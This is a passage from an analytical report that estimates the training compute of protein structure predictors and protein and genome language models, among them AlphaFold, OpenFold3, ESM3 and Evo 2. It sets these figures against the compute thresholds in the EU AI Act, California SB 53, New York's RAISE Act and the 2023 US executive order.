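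All 48 blocks need 1.2 × 10^13 operations for one forward pass. Training on each crop takes about 4.5 times as many, if recycling averages 2.5 forward passes and the backward pass takes as many operations as two more. The table applies this calculation to the three stages of OpenFold3-preview2, assuming AlphaFold 3's crop lengths and 256 crops per step.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens per crop | Operations per crop | Total FLOP |
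| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training | 131,500 | 384 | 5.4 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| Fine-tuning 1 | 8,000 | 640 | 1.9 × 10^14 | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| Fine-tuning 2 | 15,500 | 768 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| All stages | 155,000 | | | 3.4 × 10^21 |

The last stage makes up a tenth of the steps but a third of the operations, because its crops are twice as long as those in the first stage.

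This count covers only the Pairformer. Doubling it to allow for the alignment stage, the diffusion module and the confidence predictions gives about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2% of what the chips could have done in 14 days. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% or more that La and colleagues measured, even allowing for their models being three to five times larger. The count may miss some computation, and restarts and evaluation may have taken up some of the 14 days. Training OpenFold3-preview2 therefore took somewhere between 7 × 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, more likely in the lower half of that range. For a comparison with legal limits, 9 × 10^22 FLOP is the cautious figure.

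The language-model rule of six operations per parameter per token fails here, as it did for AlphaFold 2. The run processed about 17 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about one-ninetieth of the compute for the Pairformer alone.

### The cost of the distillation set

Most of OpenFold3's training examples are predicted structures. The OpenFold3 Team collected 13 million protein sequences from MGnify, a database of microbial sequences, and predicted each one's structure twice, once using known structures of related proteins as templates and once without. It kept whichever prediction had the higher confidence score. The team made the predictions with OpenFold and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 parameters. AlphaFold 3's licence forbids using that model to make training data. OpenFold describes the set as a reproduction of one that DeepMind made for AlphaFold 3, so AlphaFold 3 must have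 needed similar computation beyond the training run itself.

Jumper and colleagues' timing for AlphaFold 2, about one V100-minute for a protein of 384 residues, gives a first estimate. If every sequence were that long, 26 million predictions would take 433,000 chip-hours:

433,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 30% ≈ 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP

That is nearly two thirds of the estimate for training at the same utilisation. It leaves out the database searches for the alignments.

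A second estimate comes from El Capitan, a supercomputer with 44,544 AMD chips, on which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Columbia University and AMD predicted structures for more than 41 million proteins. *ElMerFold* (Dryden and Van Essen, 2025) reports about 2,400 structures per second on 43,200 of the chips, or 18 chip-seconds per structure. At that speed, 26 million predictions take 130,000 chip-hours, compared with 86,016 for training. The structures averaged about 3,600 atoms, which corresponds to roughly 230 residues if the count includes hydrogen atoms and 460 if it does not, so 384 is a reasonable guess for the typical length.

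Dryden and Van Essen go further and state that distillation requires more compute than training. They estimated that the larger set of 41 million would occupy all of El Capitan for more than a week, while training would take three days. However, their software improvements made the predictions 17 times faster, which would cut a week to about ten hours. The three days of training would take 3.2 million chip-hours, 37 times what OpenFold3-preview2 used, but this includes trial runs to choose the training settings. They compared expected chip time, which is a poor guide to the number of operations.

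They also give a formula for the cost of one prediction by an AlphaFold 2-type model, where S is the number of residues:

cost ≈ 347,904 × S^3 + 764,022,844 × S^2 + 300,965,502,304 × S

They label this formula as runtime, but it appears to count operations. The triangle steps of AlphaFold 2 take 1,536 operations per triple in each of 48 blocks, and a prediction passes through the blocks four times. That makes about 295,000 operations per triple, which is 85% of the first coefficient. Smaller parts of the network could account for the rest. For 384 residues the formula gives 2.5 × 10^14 operations, so 26 million predictions take 6.4 × 10^21 operations. At that count per prediction, the V100 in Jumper and colleagues' timing would have run at only about 3% of its peak speed, which makes the 2% for OpenFold3-preview2 less surprising.

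| Method | Distillation set | Training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | 433,000 (V100) or 130,000 (El Capitan) | 86,016 (H100) |
| Chip time at 30% utilisation | 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP (V100) | 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Counting operations | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | 7 × 10^21 FLOP |

The two methods' totals differ by about a factor of ten, but in both, generating the distillation set took computation on the same scale as training. This is because the team made 26 million predictions and trained on about 40 million crops, and the computation for each was similar. A prediction takes four forward passes, while a training crop takes the equivalent of about four and a half.

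Adding the two chip-time estimates gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so whether OpenFold3-preview2 passes 10^23 could depend on how a rule treats synthetic data. The compute used to generate that data is also hard to allocate, because OpenFold has published the set and other developers can train on it without generating the predictions themselves. The synthetic data also depends on earlier training runs. The distillation set relies on DeepMind's training of AlphaFold 2, and a further 125,000 RNA structures came from the first OpenFold3 preview, which NVIDIA reports was trained on about 20 million crops.

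### Other reproductions and commercial successors

Several other groups have built models on AlphaFold 3's design, including Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 (researchers at MIT), Chai-1 (Chai Discovery) and Protenix (ByteDance). Dryden and Van Essen write that reproductions such as Boltz used substantially less compute and data than AlphaFold 3. Pandit and colleagues found that many details of Boltz-2's training were not public, so they estimated its compute by scaling down from OpenFold3-preview2. Boltz-2 was trained on about 5 million structures, compared with 13 million for OpenFold3-preview2, and they assumed that compute falls in the same proportion. This gives about 33,000 H100-hours, or 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 30% utilisation.

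They call the estimate very rough, and its main assumption is weak. Training compute depends on the number and length of the crops the model processes, and a developer can go through a small dataset many times or a large one only once. A better estimate for any of these models would start from the number of steps, the batch size and the crop length. By the count above, a million crops of 384 tokens take about 10^20 FLOP in a model of AlphaFold 3's design. Chai-1 or Protenix would need several hundred million such crops to approach 10^23 FLOP.

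More compute has not reliably made these models more accurate. The OpenFold3 Team compared its model with AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Boltz-2, Chai-1 and Protenix, and found that no reproduction matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule. Yet OpenFold3-preview2 had more than twice as much computing power available as AlphaFold 3, if the usual assumptions about AlphaFold 3's hardware are right. On structures of proteins with small molecules, OpenFold3-preview2 performed about as well as Boltz-2, which may have used less than half as much compute. Differences in data, software errors and the method of choosing among several predictions could all matter more than the amount of compute.

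The contrast is greater for a narrower task. Pandit and colleagues' own model, STORM, predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein without predicting any structure. It trained in under half an hour on one L4 chip, which could have performed about 2 × 10^17 FLOP in that time. On a test of newly published measurements, its predictions correlated with experiment at 0.35, compared with 0.30 for Boltz-2. The two had similar correlations on three smaller tests, but Boltz-2 had smaller average errors on all three. STORM cannot replace a structure predictor, but it matched one on a useful drug-discovery task with perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the compute.

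Companies that have built on AlphaFold 3's approach for drug discovery differ in how much they publish. SandboxAQ released AQAffinity in January 2026 with its code, parameters and details of its training data. AQAffinity adds binding predictions to OpenFold3, so its total training compute includes OpenFold3's. Pandit and colleagues at Stanford judged that they lacked the resources to retrain AQAffinity for a fair comparison. TerraBind, another 2026 model, is proprietary, but its developers have described its design and some of its data. Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, published a report on its IsoDDE drug-discovery system in February 2026. According to Pandit and colleagues, the report gives a cut-off date for the training data but does not disclose what the data contained. Outsiders therefore cannot make even the rough estimate of compute from IsoDDE's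 dataset that they can make for Boltz-2.

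## How much computation protein and genome language models needed

Some protein and genome language models took far more computation to train than the AlphaFold models. Evo 2, a genome language model from 2025, took about 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 750 times the estimate for AlphaFold 2 and 55 times the estimate for AlphaFold 3. Among protein language models, xTrimoPGLM took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and ESM3 took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. These figures are more certain than those for structure predictors, because the rule of six operations per parameter per token works for language models.

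### Why language models take more

Structure predictors learn from solved protein structures, and laboratories have produced only about 250,000 of these. Protein language models can be trained on sequences alone. Hie (2025) explains in *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* that these models learn by reconstructing their own input, so nobody has to label the data. Genome language models learn the same way from sequences of the four DNA bases.

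With so much data available, developers can train much bigger models. AlphaFold 2 has about 97 million parameters, while the largest protein language models have around 100 billion. Each amino acid or DNA base usually counts as one token, so the compute can be calculated from the size of the model and the number of amino acids or bases it processes.

The rule leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, omits this computation because it is typically less than 10% of the total for the models it covers. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

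A small model makes a good test of the rule. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates the compute for the 150-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a family of protein language models that Meta released in 2022. The first estimate uses the rule:

500,000 steps × 2,048,000 tokens per step ≈ 1.02 × 10^12 tokens

6 × 150 million parameters × 1.02 × 10^12 tokens ≈ 9.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The second estimate of ESM-2's training compute starts from AMPLIFY, a similar model whose developers reported 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP for a million steps. ESM-2 takes 1.25 times as many operations per step but ran for half as many steps, which gives 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than 10%. For AlphaFold 2's initial training stage, the same rule gave a figure about 1,300 times lower than the hardware estimate at 40% utilisation.

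### xTrimoPGLM, worked both ways

BioMap Research and Tsinghua University built xTrimoPGLM-100B both to analyse existing proteins and to generate new ones, jobs that usually need separate models. *xTrimoPGLM* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 940 million sequences containing 200 billion residues. The model first trained on 400 billion tokens by learning to fill in hidden amino acids, then on another 600 billion with a mixture of that task and generation. The total was a trillion tokens, or about five passes through the data.

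6 × 100 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about twice the training compute of GPT-3 and 200 times the estimate for AlphaFold 2.

The hardware provides a check. Chen and colleagues used 96 Nvidia machines with eight A100 chips each, or 768 chips:

768 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s

At that speed, 6 × 10^23 operations would take 29 days. The run is usually dated from January to June 2023, which fits the training data's January 2023 cut-off. If the chips were busy for the full six months, they could have performed at most 3.7 × 10^24 operations, so the run would have used about 16% of that maximum. If the run lasted four months, the share would be 24%.

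Assuming 40% utilisation for the full six months gives 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the figure from the rule. A difference like this is expected, because a calendar period includes restarts, repairs and idle days, and large models often repeat some calculations to save memory. The figure from the rule is better because it depends only on the size of the model and the amount of data, both of which the developers published. Even at full utilisation, the hardware could have performed only about six times that many operations in six months.

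### The ESM and ProGen models

ESM-2's largest version has 15 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues put its training at a trillion tokens, in line with the count for the small version, so it took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 50 times the compute of AlphaFold 2's initial training stage, or about 30 times with fine-tuning included. Compared with AlphaFold 2 in that initial stage, ESM-2 had about 155 times as many parameters and processed 400 times as many residues. The compute ratio is far below the product of those two figures, some 60,000, because AlphaFold 2 uses each of its parameters so many times on every protein.

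EvolutionaryScale, founded by former members of Meta's protein team, followed with ESM3 in 2024. The model handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together, and users can prompt it with any combination of the three. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) used it to design a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. They report that the largest version has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion unique tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP.

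Those three numbers do not fit the rule at first sight:

6 × 98 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is less than half the reported total, probably because it counts only unique tokens. The reported compute corresponds to about 1.8 trillion tokens, so the model must have seen the data a little more than twice.

Hayes and colleagues also trained ESM3 on 236 million protein structures, nearly all of them predicted by earlier models. AlphaFold 2 needs roughly 2.5 × 10^14 operations to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues. At that rate, 236 million predictions would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 6% of the computation used to train ESM3. An estimate based on chip time would be closer to half. For OpenFold3-preview2, making the predicted structures took about as much computation as training the model.

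The newest model in the family is ESMC, which Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, released in May 2026 after training it on about 2.8 billion sequences. Biohub's model card, *ESMC 600M* (2026), lists the training compute for three sizes of the model.

| Version | Training compute | Tokens implied by the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESMC 300M | 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP | 7.0 trillion |
| ESMC 600M | 2.17 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.0 trillion |
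| ESMC 6B | 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.6 trillion |

ESMC 6B has fewer than half as many parameters as the largest ESM-2 but took about 2.6 times the compute, because it processed more than six times as many tokens. ESMC 6B took less than a quarter of the compute of ESM3. Biohub calls the two smaller versions of ESMC "overtrained", meaning it trained them on far more data than is efficient for models of their size so that users get good results from a model they can run on their own machines. Even the smallest ESMC model took four times the compute of AlphaFold 2.

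The ProGen models, which generate proteins one amino acid at a time, are somewhat smaller. According to Chen and colleagues, the largest ProGen2 model has 6.4 billion parameters and processed 350 billion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Profluent, a protein-design company, introduced ProGen3 in 2025. Its largest version has 46 billion parameters and processed 1.5 trillion tokens. The rule gives 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but ProGen3 is sparse, so the true figure is lower.

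### Evo 2 and the length of genomes

DNA offers far more training data than proteins do. Each amino acid takes three bases to encode, and the genomes of animals and plants consist mostly of DNA that encodes no protein at all. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, assembled 8.8 trillion bases, 44 times as many letters as in xTrimoPGLM's dataset. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* puts the source at more than 128,000 genomes. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them one base:

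6 × 40.3 billion parameters × 9.3 trillion tokens ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Brixi and colleagues report the same total. Evo 2 has fewer than half as many parameters as ESM3 but took twice the compute, because it was trained on far more tokens. The smaller version has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the same rule.

The total for the large version is probably a little low because it leaves out work that grows with the length of the sequence the model processes at once. That length was only 1,024 bases for most of the training, but the team extended it to a million in the last stages. The error is limited because Evo 2 replaces most of its attention layers with convolutions, which need less computation on long sequences.

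According to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, the Evo 2 team used 2,000 H100 chips. These could perform Evo 2's 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP in 13 days at peak speed, or in about 33 days at 40% utilisation, which is plausible for a run of this kind. Asimov Press also says Evo 2 used about 150 times the compute of AlphaFold, which implies 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for AlphaFold. That is closest to the 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP total for the six AlphaFold 2 runs DeepMind needed, and doesn't match either a single AlphaFold 2 run or the usual estimate for AlphaFold 3.

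| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlphaFold 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProGen2, largest (2022) | 6.4 billion | 350 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |
| ESM-2, largest (2022) | 15 billion | 1 trillion | 9 × 10^22 | 30 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 200 |
| ESM3, largest (2024) | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion (implied) | 1.07 × 10^24 | 360 |
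| Evo 2, largest (2025) | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 750 |
| ProGen3, largest (2025) | 46 billion (sparse) | 1.5 trillion | under 4.1 × 10^23 | under 140 |
| ESMC 6B (2026) | 6 billion | 6.6 trillion (implied) | 2.37 × 10^23 | 80 |

### Structure predictors built on language models

Some structure predictors contain a protein language model. AlphaFold 2 needs a new database search and alignment for every protein, but a protein language model has already been trained on millions of related sequences. For each residue, it produces a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that captures much of the information in an alignment. A folding module can then turn these embeddings into coordinates without an alignment.

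ESMFold, which Meta released with ESM-2, predicts structures from single sequences, without an alignment or a known structure as a template, according to *GeoEPred*. Each prediction takes much less computation because there is no database search, and *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* recommends such tools for large-scale work for that reason. However, the developer must first use computation to train the language model.

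ESMFold2, released together with ESMC, predicts complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, as AlphaFold 3 does. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that the model feeds embeddings from ESMC 6B into a diffusion-based structure module and matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3's accuracy across several tests. The model card, Biohub's *ESMFold2*, lists about 200 million parameters for the structure predictor itself, a thirtieth of the number in the language model.

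While the folding module trains, the language model stays frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change. It therefore needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token. If ESMFold2 processed 17 billion tokens, as OpenFold3-preview2 did, running ESMC 6B on all of them would take:

2 × 6 billion parameters × 17 billion tokens ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train ESMC 6B. A developer who downloads a trained language model benefits from a very large training run while using very little compute of their own.

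The training compute of ESMFold2 therefore depends on whether its language model, ESMC 6B, is included. If the folding module took as much compute as OpenFold3-preview2, between 7 × 10^21 and 9 × 10^22 FLOP, it would be below 10^23 FLOP on its own. With ESMC 6B included, the total would be between 2.4 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the language model would account for at least 70% of it.

| Structure predictor | Language model inside it | Compute for that language model (FLOP) |
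| --- | --- | --- |
| ESMFold | ESM-2, 3-billion-parameter version | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| ESMFold2 | ESMC 6B | 2.37 × 10^23 |
| xT-Fold | xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 |

xT-Fold is Chen and colleagues' own structure predictor. On proteins from the 2022 round of CASP it scored five points higher than ESMFold on a scale that measures how closely the predicted shape matches the real one.

There is good reason to include the language model's training compute in a structure predictor's total. The folding module is useless without the language model, and developers could otherwise stay under a limit by splitting one large run into two smaller ones. But many tools use the same language model, so including it every time would count a single run repeatedly. In a 2026 survey of 1,196 biological models, Epoch AI found that 253 started from an existing model, 58 of them from some version of ESM-2. A university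 group that adapted the largest ESM-2 in an afternoon would have to declare 9 × 10^22 FLOP, thirty times what DeepMind used for AlphaFold 2.

ESM3 is a language model that predicts protein structures itself. It represents them as tokens alongside the sequence and needs only a decoder to turn the tokens back into coordinates. Hayes and colleagues report that its largest version scored 0.895 for accuracy on a standard test, compared with 0.865 for ESMFold. A model that can predict protein structures, as AlphaFold 2 does, has therefore already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Structure prediction does not require that much, since AlphaFold 2 used a few thousandths of it, but a tool that predicts protein structures can no longer be assumed to need little compute.

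### The gap to specialised models and to frontier AI

Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times the training compute of the top specialised models. It had compute estimates for 163 biological models, of which 66 were protein or nucleotide language models and 97 were specialised models such as AlphaFold. To follow the largest runs in each group, it kept only models that ranked among the top four by compute when they came out.

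The gap is wider between individual models from about the same time. The largest ESM-2 took about 30 times the compute of AlphaFold 2, and ESM3 took about 26 times that of AlphaFold 3. The gap could be even wider, because the AlphaFold estimates probably overstate how heavily the chips were used. But it almost disappears for a tool like ESMFold2 when its total includes the language model's compute. Tenfold is a fair round number for the two groups as a whole, but the ratio for a particular pair can be very different.

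In its 2026 survey of biological language models, Epoch AI found that reported training compute ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. It put the largest runs two orders of magnitude below frontier AI training. According to Epoch AI, the gap exists because data limits what these models can do more than compute does.

Evo 2 is much closer in training compute to well-known general models than to the frontier. Brixi and colleagues compare their total with estimates for several of these models. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.64 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 times as much as Evo 2. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP, about one and a half times as much as Evo 2. DeepSeek-V3 is sparse and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, slightly fewer than Evo 2 uses for each base. A limit low enough to stop a model like DeepSeek-V3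 would come close to stopping Evo 2, while AlphaFold 2 would remain a thousand times below it.

These comparisons cover only publicly known training runs. Few of the models in Epoch AI's survey have a compute estimate, and Epoch AI knows little about what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies train for their own use. Any company with 2,000 H100s available for about a month could train a model as large as Evo 2 without announcing it.

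## The general thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26

AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about 3,000 times less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 30,000 times less than the 10^26 in US rules. AlphaFold 3 took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, 250 times less than the EU threshold and 2,500 times less than the US one. The largest biological language models are much closer to the thresholds but are also under both. None of these rules forbids a training run because of its size, and the ones now in force apply only to general-purpose models.

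### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of widespread harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

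A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the compute before the main training run starts, so the notice may come before any training. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting incidents, testing the model with deliberate attacks and securing it against theft.

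These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Enforcement began a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Blocking a model from the market is a severe penalty, but it only affects that model's release and does not stop anyone from training a model of that size.

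The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing a report of an internal note, lists a review of the figure among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and dozens of models looked set to pass the threshold within months. Raising the figure to keep it near the frontier would leave AlphaFold even further below it. However, Article 51 also gives algorithmic improvement as a reason to change the figure, which could justify lowering it.

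### The US figure of 10^26

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the threshold into state law for a narrower group of models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. AlphaFold has one kind of output, the positions of atoms, so it would fall outside this definition regardless of its size.

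Anyone who releases a frontier model in California must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

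New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions of foundation and frontier models but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

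Under the New York law, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the law's running costs. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer that files it and pays can train a model of any size, so this provision is a registration requirement, not a cap on training. The law exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic research on AI models.

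| Rule | Threshold | Models covered | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | General-purpose | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents |
| 2023 US executive order | 10^26 | Any model | Revoked in January 2025 | Notify, share results of safety tests |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Foundation models | In force since January 2026 | Publish reports, report incidents |
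| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Foundation models | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |

California's figure may change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still applies to models at the frontier. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purpose of the state's rules.

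### How large the margins are

The table divides each threshold by the estimated training compute of the main biological models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^25 | Times below 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2, one run | 3 × 10^21 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| AlphaFold 2, all six runs | 1.8 × 10^22 | 560 | 5,600 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 4 × 10^22 | 250 | 2,500 |
| OpenFold3-preview2, cautious figure | 9 × 10^22 | 110 | 1,100 |
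| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 17 | 170 |
| ESM3, largest | 1.07 × 10^24 | 9 | 93 |
| Evo 2, largest | 2.25 × 10^24 | 4.4 | 44 |

The hardware firmly limits how far estimates of AlphaFold 2's training compute could be too low. DeepMind's chips could have performed at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations in one 11-day run, which is 1,300 times below 10^25. Six such runs with every chip at peak speed would total 4.5 × 10^22 operations, 220 times below the threshold. Even a hundred further full-length experiments at ordinary utilisation, for which there is no direct evidence, would leave the project's total about 30 times below it.

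The estimate for AlphaFold 3 is less certain, but only a very large error would put the model above either threshold. At 30% utilisation, the 256 A100 chips that estimates usually assume would need 13 years to perform 10^25 operations. Even if DeepMind used ten times as much chip time as that estimate assumes and kept every chip at peak speed, the total would be 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the EU's threshold and a seventieth of the American one.

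Evo 2 is much closer to the 10^25 threshold. A large error in its total is unlikely, and even tripling it would give 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still under 10^25. At 40% utilisation, the 2,000 H100 chips reportedly used for Evo 2 could perform 10^25 operations in about five months and 10^26 in four years. A biological language model could therefore pass the EU's threshold with hardware that one laboratory has already used. Whether the EU's rules applied to it would then depend on the definition of a general-purpose model.

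### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

The 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose models, which the AI Act defines as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers cannot easily check their models against such a broad definition, so the Commission added an indicative test in its guidelines. A model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

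The number is based on the compute that developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters on a large dataset. The guidelines give eight such models as examples, with totals from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier draft suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its original examples, smaller models that non-commercial groups had trained for research, did not represent what the law was meant to cover. AlphaFold 3 would have exceeded the draft figure but still failed the second half of the test, because it does not generate language, images or video.

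Several examples in the guidelines concern narrow models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative number. Models for chess, video games, weather patterns or physical systems fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model because they don't generate language, images or video. A speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both parts of the test because it generates text, but the Commission excludes it too if transcribing is all it does well. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently do many different things.

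AlphaFold is very similar to the example of a model for physical systems, which is outside the law's chapter on general-purpose models even though it has about 25 times the training compute of AlphaFold 3. On this reading, a structure predictor could pass 10^25 FLOP without triggering the presumption of systemic risk.

Protein and genome language models are harder to classify. Evo 2, ESM3, xTrimoPGLM and ESMC 6B are all above 10^23 FLOP, and they produce strings of letters that could be called text. None of the Commission's examples is a biological model, and the Commission explains that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A sequence of amino acids doesn't allow that in the ordinary sense. Even if it did count as text, the exception for narrow models would probably apply. A model that designs proteins and also answers general questions in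 English would have a much weaker case for that exception.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission can amend the guidelines but appears not to have done so since July 2025. If a biological language model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP did count as general-purpose, its provider would face a moderate burden. The provider would have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission exempts freely released open-source models from most of the documentation.

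The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, but only if it is a general-purpose model. A specialised tool with dangerous biological capabilities would be outside this part of the Act regardless of its training compute.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission counts computation differently for its 10^23 test and its 10^25 presumption. The 10^23 count includes only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The 10^25 count is cumulative and includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts towards the 10^25 total.

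There is an important exception for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which the developer can leave out. The cumulative count also excludes:

- the training of a parent model that produced the synthetic data;
- evaluations, and experiments that only taught the researchers something;
- calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

For AlphaFold 3, the initial training and the later fine-tuning on longer crops both count toward the cumulative total, at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP together. Generating the predicted structures in its distillation set also counts if DeepMind kept them private. OpenFold's reproduction of that set took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the chip-time method, including predictions that the team discarded. If DeepMind's set took the same, the total for AlphaFold 3 is about 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times below the EU's threshold. If the chips ran at peak speed throughout,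 the total would be 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 30 times below the threshold. The training of the earlier model that predicted the structures does not count, and neither do DeepMind's failed experiments.

Because of the exception for public data, OpenFold could leave the compute for its published distillation set out of its total, while a company that did the same work in private would have to include it. The difference is too small to matter at 10^25, but counting that compute would more than double the total for a model like AlphaFold 3.

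Under the guidelines, when a developer builds existing parameters into a new model, the compute used to train those parameters counts towards the new model's cumulative total. The total for ESMFold2 would therefore include the compute used to train ESMC 6B, the language model it contains, and would be up to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Providers may estimate training compute from either chip time or a count of operations, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The Commission offers the shortcut of six operations per parameter per token only for some large language models. For AlphaFold, the shortcut would understate compute by a factor of hundreds or more.

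The California and New York laws count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. They do not mention synthetic data, so AlphaFold 3's total would probably stay at 4 × 10^22 FLOP under their wording.

A biological tool could reach these thresholds much sooner if its developer started from a large general model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about one and a half times the compute used to train Evo 2. California and New York have no such allowance. A drug company that fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would already be over the threshold, and would have to argue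 that its tool was no longer designed for generality.

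## The 10^23 threshold for biological-sequence models

The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. AlphaFold 2 used about 3% of that amount, and AlphaFold 3 probably used less than half. OpenFold3-preview2 is too close to the threshold to say confidently whether it exceeded it. The largest protein and genome language models are above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM by a factor of six and Evo 2 by a factor of 22. No known biological model has exceeded any of the higher reporting thresholds. The government never issued a final regulation to apply the biological threshold, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

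### The clause and the duties it triggered

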